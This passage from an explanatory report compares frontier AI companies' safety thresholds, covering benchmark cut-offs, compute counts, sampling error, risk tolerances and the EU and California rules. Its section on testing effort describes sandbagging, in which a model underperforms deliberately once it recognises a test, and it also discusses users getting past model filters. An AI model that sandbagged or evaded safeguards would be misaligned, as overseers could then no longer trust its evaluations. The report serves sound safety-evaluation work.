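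Numerical thresholds were also rare. Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantifying the signs of danger they watch for, and none scored above 10% for quantifying how well their safeguards against misuse must work. Stelling and colleagues give an example of such a threshold, a 1% limit on how often users can get past a model's safeguards.

However, the assessment gives credit for qualitative risk tolerances. Meta's scored 75% because it listed specific outcomes that the company must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

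Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. It would get 54% overall, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. It would get only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, the lowest score of the four groups of criteria. They suggest that good methods for analysing and evaluating risks may not exist yet. If so, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum are right that measurement is immature, though this doesn't explain why companies have not adopted the methods their competitors already use.

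### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend on words of degree. A framework gets 25% if it "partially" addresses a criterion and 50% if it "moderately" addresses it, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundary is not always sharp. A framework that got 25% on every criterion would get 50% if the assessor were consistently one step more generous. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore not very meaningful, though the gap between Anthropic and Cohere probably is.

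Several researchers reviewed the scores and discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it isn't evidence that a separate team would reach the same ones. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check them.

The assessment has other limits that affect how it bears on thresholds:

- The researchers scored whether a company had a commitment and not how good it was. A company could do well by publishing a precise threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.
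- They read only the frameworks, and a company may not do what it promises on paper. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share evaluation results.
- They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Naver's 2024 framework, both of which the companies have since replaced.
- SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this.

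Other assessors have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Much of the difference arises because AI Lab Watch also considered research and other evidence of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covered a broad range of practices too, but the institute shared SaferAI's concern about missing quantitative thresholds.

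### What the EU and California require

European and Californian law now give companies different reasons to choose qualitative or quantitative thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

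A signatory may add other factors, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. It may also use criteria other than tiers, but not for the four risks the Code singles out: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A tier based only on intended use or generality would therefore not be enough for these risks. Naver's matrices would fail the first condition, and NVIDIA's table would meet it only in part, because it lists the capabilities a model is designed to have.

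A threshold can be measurable without being numerical. For example, assessors can observe whether a model breaks into a fully updated browser without human help. "Meaningful uplift" is harder to defend as measurable unless the company also states what it will measure and how much uplift counts as meaningful.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company assesses those thresholds. The thresholds can have several tiers, but the law doesn't require them to be measurable.

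The legislators set numerical thresholds for the harm in a catastrophic risk, which must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They used qualitative terms for the model's connection to that harm, requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and that the developer's model "materially contribute" to it. Companies and courts will have to work out what these terms mean.

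SB 53 gives companies an incentive to be vague, because California's attorney general could more easily prove in court that a company broke a promise to act at a 15-point cut-off than a promise to act on "meaningful" uplift. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that has to publish a framework, but the embarrassment might hurt the company more. The European Code creates the opposite incentive, because a signatory with vague tiers has arguably broken its commitments.

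A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of its legally enforceable documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised the separate framework as weaker than the policy, with nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally (reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

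### What would count as breaching a qualitative tier

Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that gives beginners "meaningful uplift" with a known biological weapon, then releases one that raises their success rate in a trial by six percentage points. If the attorney general sued, both sides could find experts to support them, and a judge would struggle to call the company's reading of "meaningful" unreasonable.

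The state would have a better chance in some other situations:

- The result is extreme. If the success rate rose from 10% to 80%, no sensible reading of "meaningful" would exclude it.
- The company's own records contradict its verdict. Its testers might have concluded that the model belonged in the high tier before an executive changed the rating without giving a reason.
- The company is inconsistent. It might have called a six-point rise meaningful for one model and not for the next.
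- The company skipped a step. If it promised to test every model before release and didn't test this one, nobody needs to interpret "meaningful" at all.

Most of these cases depend on evidence that only the company has. A qualitative tier is therefore much easier to enforce if the company must record each decision and the reasons for it in writing.

An early dispute under SB 53 was about what OpenAI's framework required. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at this rating to keep the model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards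 only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

Both sides accepted the tier but disagreed about what it required, so a clearer sentence about the safeguards would have helped, while a numerical threshold for "High" would not.

The European Commission has not yet established how exact a tier must be to count as measurable. It has been able to fine developers only since August 2026.

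### Early screens, release decisions and public commitments

The best kind of threshold depends on what a company will use it to decide. An early screen only decides which models get further tests, so a false alarm wastes some staff time, while a miss could let a dangerous model through unexamined. A company can use rough numerical thresholds here if it sets them low. It can also use several triggers and test any model that meets one of them. These triggers could include a certain amount of training compute, a certain score on a general benchmark, training data from biology or chemistry, the model's intended use, or its generality.

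A decision to release a model is harder, because both kinds of mistake are serious. A numerical threshold would miss dangers that the test doesn't cover, but a company relying only on judgement could rationalise a release. A framework can combine the two by using judgement mainly to move models into the high tier. A model that exceeds the cut-off goes there automatically. Assessors can also put a model there for other reasons, but they can remove one only if someone independent of the company agrees and the company publishes the reasons. OpenAI already sets numerical performance levels before it tests a model, but its final "holistic judgment" can override them in either direction.

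Some precautions take so little effort that a company can apply them without settling borderline cases. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided to write a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This approach works well when the precaution is a report, but it would be much harder to accept if the precaution were to stop training.

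A company should write as much of its public commitment as it can in terms that outsiders can check. Even if it can't yet measure how dangerous a model is, it can give dates for its tests, name the people who decide, publish results and list what must happen at each tier. Where it has to use a vague word such as "meaningful", it can promise to have two teams classify each model separately, apply the higher tier if they disagree, and publish the disagreement.

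Such promises let outsiders check whether a company followed its procedure, but not whether its decision was right. Anthropic commissions a third party to review its policy about once a year, and the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can check whether staff wrote every report on time, but has no mandate to decide whether they put the model on the correct side of the threshold.

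## Setting a cut-off on a measured capability or on computing power

A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its verdicts has to write down more than a number. Setting a quantitative threshold takes six decisions, in this order:

1. Choose the quantity to measure.
2. Fix the test, including how hard testers will try to bring out the model's full ability.
3. Set the cut-off.
4. Add a safety margin.
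5. Name the action that follows and who decides on it.
6. Say when staff will measure again.

If one of these is missing, two assessors can agree on the number and still choose different tiers. Naver never named the quantity that had to grow sixfold, so its trigger failed at the first step.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the simplest quantity to use, because developers count arithmetic operations and don't have to test the model at all. They can start from the model or from the hardware:

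- A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.
- If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can use both methods on the same model. If the results differ widely, someone has probably made a mistake or left out a training run.

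*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to AI, gives the European and federal American figures in this table:

| Rule | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the government |
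| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The law covers the model |
| Microsoft's framework, February 2025 to February 2026 | 10²⁶ in pre-training | Staff ran initial capability tests |

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is separate from the 10²³ operations it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The 400-billion-parameter model in the first calculation is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's threshold.

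Engineers can still get different totals if nobody has written down what to count. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses 35 billion at a time (Microsoft AI, 2026). If its developers had trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the right count would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below every threshold in the table. An engineer who mistakenly used all trillion parameters would get 1.8 × 10²⁶, above all of them. A framework also has to specify whether to include failed training runs and the operations another model used to write the training data. Once a company has settled these points, two engineers with the same records will nearly always agree.

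### Why compute is a loose guide to danger

Engineers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would no longer cover every model with that ability. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

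A developer can also add abilities after the main training run with little extra compute, especially by training one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. The AI company xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) describes distillation as "highly effective in quickly reproducing advanced capabilities" with far less compute than the original model needed. In it, xAI says it guards against outsiders using its models' written reasoning for this purpose. A model distilled this way could have much of the original's ability with a small fraction of its training compute.

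People can get more out of a finished model by using more compute when they run it, letting it reason for longer, make several attempts, or work alongside copies of itself. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), customers can run that model as a single agent or as several agents working together. The choice can change what the model achieves but doesn't change how much compute was used to train it.

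Compute thresholds also miss small specialised models, such as the drug-discovery tool that proposed toxic molecules. These weaknesses matter less if a company uses compute only as one of several triggers for further tests.

### Choosing what to test

A test score can be a much better indicator of potential harm than a count of computing operations, provided the test measures the right thing. In Amazon's 2025 evaluation of its Nova Premier model, two plausible tests gave different results. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, reports that the model answered more cybersecurity questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better on 40 practical hacking challenges. A company with a cut-off based on the questions might have restricted Nova Premier for knowledge it couldn't yet use.

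The opposite mistake is to choose a test that a dangerous model can pass. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set a limit on dishonesty as its safeguard against loss of control. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The limit is weak even as a test of honesty, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

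A cut-off can combine ability with cost. An example framework that METR wrote for companies to adapt treats a model as unacceptable if it can carry out cyberattacks like those of a national government for no more than it would cost to hire people to do so. Including cost brings the cut-off closer to the real danger, because attackers have little reason to use a model if hiring hackers costs far less. But assessors would need to know what such attacks cost, and governments rarely publish that.

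### xAI's draft numbers

Few companies have put cut-offs on named tests. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 20 February, contains the longest list:

| Test | Example cut-off | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, practical laboratory questions | 15% | Experts 22.1%, best models 35.4% |
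| WMDP-Bio, hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA, repairing laboratory instructions | 50% | Experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench, finding errors in laboratory instructions | 20% | Experts 38.4% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 30% | Best model 35%, with ten attempts |
| WMDP-Cyber, hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

Existing models had already exceeded four of the six cut-offs in xAI's draft, which makes sense because xAI meant to use them to judge safeguards. The draft says that safeguards are adequate only if a model's scores are within the limits, so a very able model could apparently pass by refusing to answer. A low score could therefore result from limited ability or from safeguards, and the score alone would not show which.

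xAI wrote "e.g." before every figure in its draft and planned to choose the final figures later. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development".

Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" of xAI to release Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025 and wondered what tests the company had run. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cybersecurity figures, but it is hard to say that xAI broke a commitment. The figures were examples, and the draft didn't apply to Grok 4 if engineers were already working on it in February.

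The August framework contained none of the six cut-offs but kept the limit on dishonesty. It added a limit on safeguards, requiring models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had developed this test with SecureBio for internal use, so outsiders could not repeat it. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because if a model has a 5% chance of answering each forbidden question, someone who asks 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

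Both limits remained in the December 2025 version but not in the version of 30 June 2026. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), staff review "risk tiers" whose boundaries the company doesn't state, and reach a final decision through "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

xAI published no explanation for any of these revisions, according to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, who traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks. Thresholds repeatedly lost their numbers, and 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Language models helped to classify the changes and no second person did so independently, so the exact share is uncertain. But anyone can confirm what happened to xAI's numbers by reading the documents in order.

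### Magic's single trigger

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* sets its main threshold on one public test, a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, which is a collection of competitive programming problems. If a model exceeds this score, Magic must add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and plans for safeguards, before it develops the model much further or releases it. Exceeding the threshold doesn't automatically classify the model as dangerous.

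A programming score is a rough but sensible cut-off for Magic to use, because good programming may be an early sign of skill in hacking or AI research. It is a poor guide to Magic's other main concern, help with biological weapons, because a model could fail most of the programming problems and still know a great deal about viruses.

Magic's trigger is also out of date. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench in June 2026, and Microsoft AI describes it only as among the strongest models of its size. Any competitive coding model would now set off the trigger, so it no longer helps Magic decide which of its models need a closer look.

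Testers call a test saturated when most good models score near the top. On a mathematics test where MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97%, for instance, an improved model can gain at most three points, however much better it is. The company then needs a harder test, but it can't reuse the old cut-off, because 50% on the new test may represent far more ability than 50% on the old one. It can find the equivalent cut-off by running both tests on several models and comparing their scores, but it has to do this before the old test becomes saturated.

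### How hard the testers try

The same model can get very different scores depending on how many attempts it has, what tools it can use and whether its safety filters are on. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each try has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. If the cut-off were 30%, the model would score below it when testers counted one attempt and above it when they counted ten.

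xAI's draft left this open. The 35% it gave for comparison on Cybench allowed ten attempts, but the 30% cut-off came with no number of attempts. xAI and Magic, which relied most on numbers, were also the only two companies with capability thresholds that METR did not credit with a commitment to full elicitation. A precise score is worth little if the company can lower it by trying less hard.

Testers should also evaluate the strongest version available to customers. xAI ran the evaluations in its Grok 4.20 model card with a single agent unless it stated otherwise, although customers could also run several agents together. If several agents perform better than one, the single-agent scores understate what customers can do.

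A model that recognises a test may do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Testers can look for it by disguising the tasks as ordinary work and comparing the scores with those from the undisguised test, or by training the model briefly on similar tasks. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already.

If a model scores 12% on the ordinary test and 24% on the disguised one, and the cut-off is 20%, the company should use the 24%. A model can hide an ability, but it can't solve tasks beyond its ability unless it cheats or has seen the answers.

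### Sampling error

The result of even a perfectly run test depends partly on luck, because testers can use only a sample of the tasks they care about. Suppose a company's cut-off is 20% of tasks solved, and its model solves 8 out of 50, or 16%. That score puts the model in the lower tier, but a slightly different set of 50 tasks could easily have given 22%.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much room there is for such luck. It is a range calculated from the result, using a method that would capture the model's true success rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The Wilson interval, which Zhu also uses because it works well for small samples, gives these ranges for a model that keeps solving 16% of the tasks:

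| Tasks | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 8.3% to 28.5% |
| 100 | 16 | 10.1% to 24.4% |
| 200 | 32 | 11.6% to 21.7% |
| 400 | 64 | 12.7% to 19.9% |

A test of 50 tasks can't show whether the model is above or below the 20% cut-off, because the interval includes rates well above and well below it. About 400 tasks would bring the upper end of the interval just below the cut-off. A model closer to the cut-off needs a much bigger test, and for a model at 18%, the company would need more than 1,500 tasks.

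The company therefore has to decide in advance whether to compare the cut-off with the score or with the upper end of the interval. If it uses the score, a model that can really solve 25% of such tasks has about a 16% chance of solving fewer than 10 out of 50 and ending up in the lower tier. If staff run three such tests and report the lowest score, the chance rises to about 42%. Using the upper end makes this mistake much rarer but puts some harmless models in the higher tier.

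This choice makes a big difference on a small test. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so xAI's example cut-off of 30% corresponds to 12 of them. A company that used the upper end of the interval could clear only models that solved 6 or fewer.

A larger test reduces the effect of chance on the score but not other errors. If testers forget to give the model the tools it needs, even a 400-task test will underestimate what it can do. The confidence interval is also valid only if the tasks are independent. Forty questions about the same experiment may provide much less information than forty independent ones, since a model that misunderstands the experiment will get most of them wrong.

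### A margin for later improvement

Besides luck, another reason to leave a margin is that users may find better ways to prompt a model after its release or connect it to new tools. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies estimate such gains from past experience and justify the size of the margin. In the invented example, if better tools and prompts have typically added five percentage points between one round of tests and the next, the company should use 15% as its working limit. The model that solved 64 of 400 tasks would then be in the higher tier after all, because even its score of 16% exceeds that limit.

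A company can tell that its margin is too small when a model passes one round of testing and far exceeds the cut-off in the next without being retrained. A margin that is too large is harder to notice because it looks like caution, so the company may restrict harmless models for years without learning that it didn't need to.

Companies have become less specific about safety margins. Stelling and colleagues note that the first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a numerical safety buffer that was missing from version 2.2. In its 2026 framework, xAI promises to include a "margin of security" but doesn't say how large it is.

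### Nova Premier's scores and Amazon's verdict

Amazon published both its scores and the reasoning behind its verdict, so its evaluation shows how a company combines numerical tests with a threshold defined in words. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its expert-level instruction gives "material uplift" beyond public tools and lets a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon.

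Amazon set no pass mark on the biology tests, but xAI's draft used three of the same ones. The comparison is rough, because the two companies may have tested in different ways:

| Test | Questions | Nova Premier | 95% interval | xAI's example cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 84% | 82% to 86% | 65% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 48% | 39% to 57% | 50% |
| BioLP-bench | 800 | 23% | 20.2% to 26.0% | 20% |

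Nova Premier is clearly over the first cut-off. Its ProtocolQA result is too close to the cut-off to tell whether it is over. It appears to be just over the third, but the 800 questions in BioLP-bench cover only 11 laboratory protocols, so the interval understates the true uncertainty. Amazon nonetheless found the model safe to release. Both positions could be reasonable, because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from building a weapon.

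Amazon also had an outside consultancy, Nemesys Insights, ask the model 120 questions chosen to detect dangerous help, and experts assessed the answers. Krishna and colleagues report that the model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold.

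Readers learn far more about the model from this than they would from a single score, but they can't work out what result would have led Amazon to the opposite conclusion. If the next model averages 9 for completeness, two careful assessors could disagree about whether that is enough.

The evaluation also shows why testers should switch off safety filters when they measure ability. In one hacking challenge, Nova Premier planned an attack correctly, but a filter stopped it before it wrote the working code. The failure counted towards a low score, although the attack might have worked for someone who bypassed the filter. METR, which reviewed Amazon's tests of automated AI research, found no sign of hidden abilities but still recommended repeating some of the tests without the safeguards to rule out sandbagging.

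### Who acts on the result

A cut-off has no effect unless someone has to act when a model crosses it. xAI's draft allowed the company to release a model that exceeded a cut-off if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, for example because the model would help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers. The benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks, but the person making the exception would be comparing a measured score with an unmeasured benefit. If the company publishes its scores, anyone can see when it has released a model above the cut-off.

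Who receives the result also matters. Stelling and colleagues report that Amazon's testers send any result above a threshold to the head of the model development team, who has an obvious interest in releasing the model, and to the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. G42 gives the job to a board that includes its chief responsible AI officer, its head of technology risk and its general counsel, and it was the only one of the twelve companies with a dedicated management committee for risk. At OpenAI, a safety group advises the leadership, which can decide without it, though the company's board can reverse the decision.

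Someone also has to control changes to the cut-off. Magic's staff need the board's approval to replace a benchmark, and outside safety advisers contribute to that decision. The company can still retire a saturated test, but a team whose model has just failed can't quietly choose an easier one.

### When to test again

The longer a company waits between tests, the longer a model can be over the cut-off without anyone knowing. Suppose a model scores 12%, the cut-off is 20%, and better tools raise its score by one point a month. It reaches the cut-off after eight months. A company that tests every three months finds out one month later, while one that tests once a year finds out four months later.

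Magic committed to testing every quarter. Under its June 2026 framework, xAI carries out a full assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller ones after an update, a serious incident or a change in how people use the model, but it doesn't commit to these. Google DeepMind's commitment is even looser, because it replaced a fixed schedule with "regular" evaluations.

A testing schedule based only on dates can miss a sudden jump in capability between tests, and one based only on training compute would miss improvements that come from better tools. In the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic used both time and compute. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for how often they promised to test.

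### What a precise number settles

If the company in the invented example wrote down all six decisions, its rule might read: "Staff will run the 400 tasks every three months, with filters off, the listed tools available and ten attempts at each task. If the upper end of the 95% interval is 15% or more, the model goes in the high tier and the safety committee must withhold it until safeguards are in place." Two assessors with the same test records would have almost nothing to disagree about. An outsider could also tell if the company had skipped a round or released a model too early.

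Assessors could still agree on the wrong tier. If all 400 tasks were about repairing laboratory instructions, a model that was poor at those repairs but excellent at designing toxins would pass every time. Exact rules can make such a gap harder to notice, because assessors who never disagree have less reason to ask whether the test covers the danger.

The test also cannot justify setting the cut-off at 20% rather than 10% or 40%, because that choice depends on how much harm the company is willing to risk.

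## Stating the acceptable risk in numbers

A company can justify a cut-off by deriving it from its risk tolerance. A complete risk tolerance includes the size of the harm, its maximum acceptable probability and the time period, such as "at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more".

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Regulators of older industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several, including those of the US aviation and UK nuclear regulators. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* adds the US limit for nuclear reactors.

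| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, United States | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Nuclear power, Britain | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |

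Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that an aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

Britain's two figures divide risk into three tiers. In the middle tier, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further reduction would far exceed its benefit.

A company has to specify whether its risk tolerance covers one model or all of them, and one kind of attack or several, because the risks add up. A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the American limit, would average one damaged core per century. If ten AI companies each offered five models, and each model added a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, the world could expect a catastrophe about every 200 years. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch,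 then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

Limits on acceptable risk vary widely between industries, so an AI company has no standard figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### From a tolerance to a required safeguard

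Staff can't check a yearly probability directly, so Campos and colleagues propose translating it into things they can measure. Their method links three quantities:

1. **The tolerance**, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage.
2. **A threshold on a risk indicator**, which is usually a score on a test of what the model can do.
3. **A threshold on the safeguards**, such as how rarely users get past the model's filters or how hard its weights are to steal.

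A risk model connects the three quantities by breaking a path to harm into steps and estimating the probability or size of each. Once a company has set any two, the third follows. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an invented example in which a model that scores 60% on the hacking test Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the risk within a tolerance of 1% per year.

Companies have few safeguards against the worst risks, so Campos and colleagues expect that in practice they will start with the safeguards they have and work out the most capable model they can safely develop. If a company can't make its safeguards strong enough, it must stop development until it can.

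When the size of a harm is hard to estimate, the proposal would let a company describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. The example given is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Assessors could still disagree about how much damage counts. A numerical tolerance can also be lax, and this one would allow such an attack about once a decade.

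Koessler and colleagues advise companies to set a risk tolerance, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They argue that risk estimates should inform release decisions but are still too unreliable to determine them. For example, an estimate above the tolerance could oblige staff to notify the board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release.

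They still see two advantages in having a risk tolerance. A company can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it is less likely to accidentally treat one much more strictly than the other. It also has to decide what is acceptable before it knows how risky its new model is, when it has less reason to choose a convenient answer. But staff who know the limit may be tempted to produce an estimate just below it. One remedy is to have different people estimate different steps, so that none of them controls the total.

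### How close OpenAI and Meta come

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. To turn the definition into a risk tolerance, the company would have to add the maximum yearly probability of such harm it would accept.

Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent. Under version 2 of its framework, an outcome qualifies if it is plausible, catastrophic, not currently possible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to put right. One example is a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Meta doesn't state how many casualties or how large a loss, and it gives no probability. It also doesn't publish the "acceptable levels" of risk at which it would continue developing a "critical" model.

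Meta has a sensible rule for risks it can't estimate. It can classify a model as critical if the model introduces a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity staff cannot put a limit on. A company with a numerical risk tolerance would need a similar rule, because otherwise staff could treat a missing estimate as zero.

### Two attempts a year

This invented example shows how a company could calculate the safeguards it needs. Suppose small groups worldwide make a total of two attempts a year to carry out a particular biological attack. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the company's model and a 0.3% chance with it.

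- Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 per year, or one every 500 years.
- With the model and no safeguards, it is 2 × 0.003 = 0.006 per year.
- The model therefore adds 0.004 attacks per year, or one every 250 years.

If the company will accept an increase of 0.0001 per year, its safeguards must remove 97.5% of the 0.004 added risk, leaving 2.5% (0.0001 ÷ 0.004).

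The tolerance has to apply to the increase in risk from the model, because the risk without the model is already 20 times the tolerance and no safeguard on the model could bring the total below it. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase for dangers that existed before AI, and stating it in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

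The company probably knows least about the number of attempts, because groups that plan such attacks hide them. If it keeps every other figure the same, the results are:

| Attempts per year | Attacks the model adds per year | Share of the increase that safeguards must remove | Share that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 99.75% | 0.25% |

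The added risk and the share that may remain both change a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows. With 0.2 attempts per year, the company could release the model even if a quarter of attackers got its full help. With 20 attempts per year, it could release the model only if no more than one attacker in 400 got that help. Below 0.05 attempts per year, it would need no safeguards.

The model might also lead more people to attempt attacks. If attempts rose from two to four per year, the expected number of attacks would be 4 × 0.003 = 0.012, an increase of 0.01. The safeguards would then have to remove 99% of that increase.

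A company that knows the required share still has to measure what share of determined attackers its safeguards stop. A filter that blocks 97.5% of single requests will stop a smaller share of attackers, because they can keep trying.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Researchers can measure some of these inputs. For example, the developers of the Beam model gave people without specialist training five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. But it also notes that the trial was small and had a significant outlier, so any firm conclusion is doubtful. Participants only wrote plans, so the trial could not show how many would have succeeded in a laboratory.

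Most other inputs come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates. (Testers also use "elicitation" for something unrelated, bringing out a model's abilities.) Each expert typically gives an estimate and a range, discusses the reasons with the others, and then revises the estimate.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of success for one step of a cyberattack. The researchers asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware with a language model's help, if a given Cybench task was the hardest the model could solve. They set the chance without a model at 25%. Seven experts completed the exercise, but the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining estimates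 were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the most advanced tasks.

Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For the fourth of the five tasks, the final answers in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of the other group answered 33%. The first group thought the model would add at least 30 percentage points, and the second thought it would add 8. Both groups had seen the same evidence, but the first believed that a model this good at puzzles would make criminals with limited skills far more capable, while the second thought real malware development was too messy for puzzles to be a good guide.

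*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a success. The researchers approached 43 experts for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and even this required 50 estimates from each of them. According to SaferAI's post, the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

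For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

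Moderate disagreements about each input can easily produce a gap of this size when a model multiplies its inputs. If one panel's estimate for each of four factors is 1.8 times another's, its total is 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

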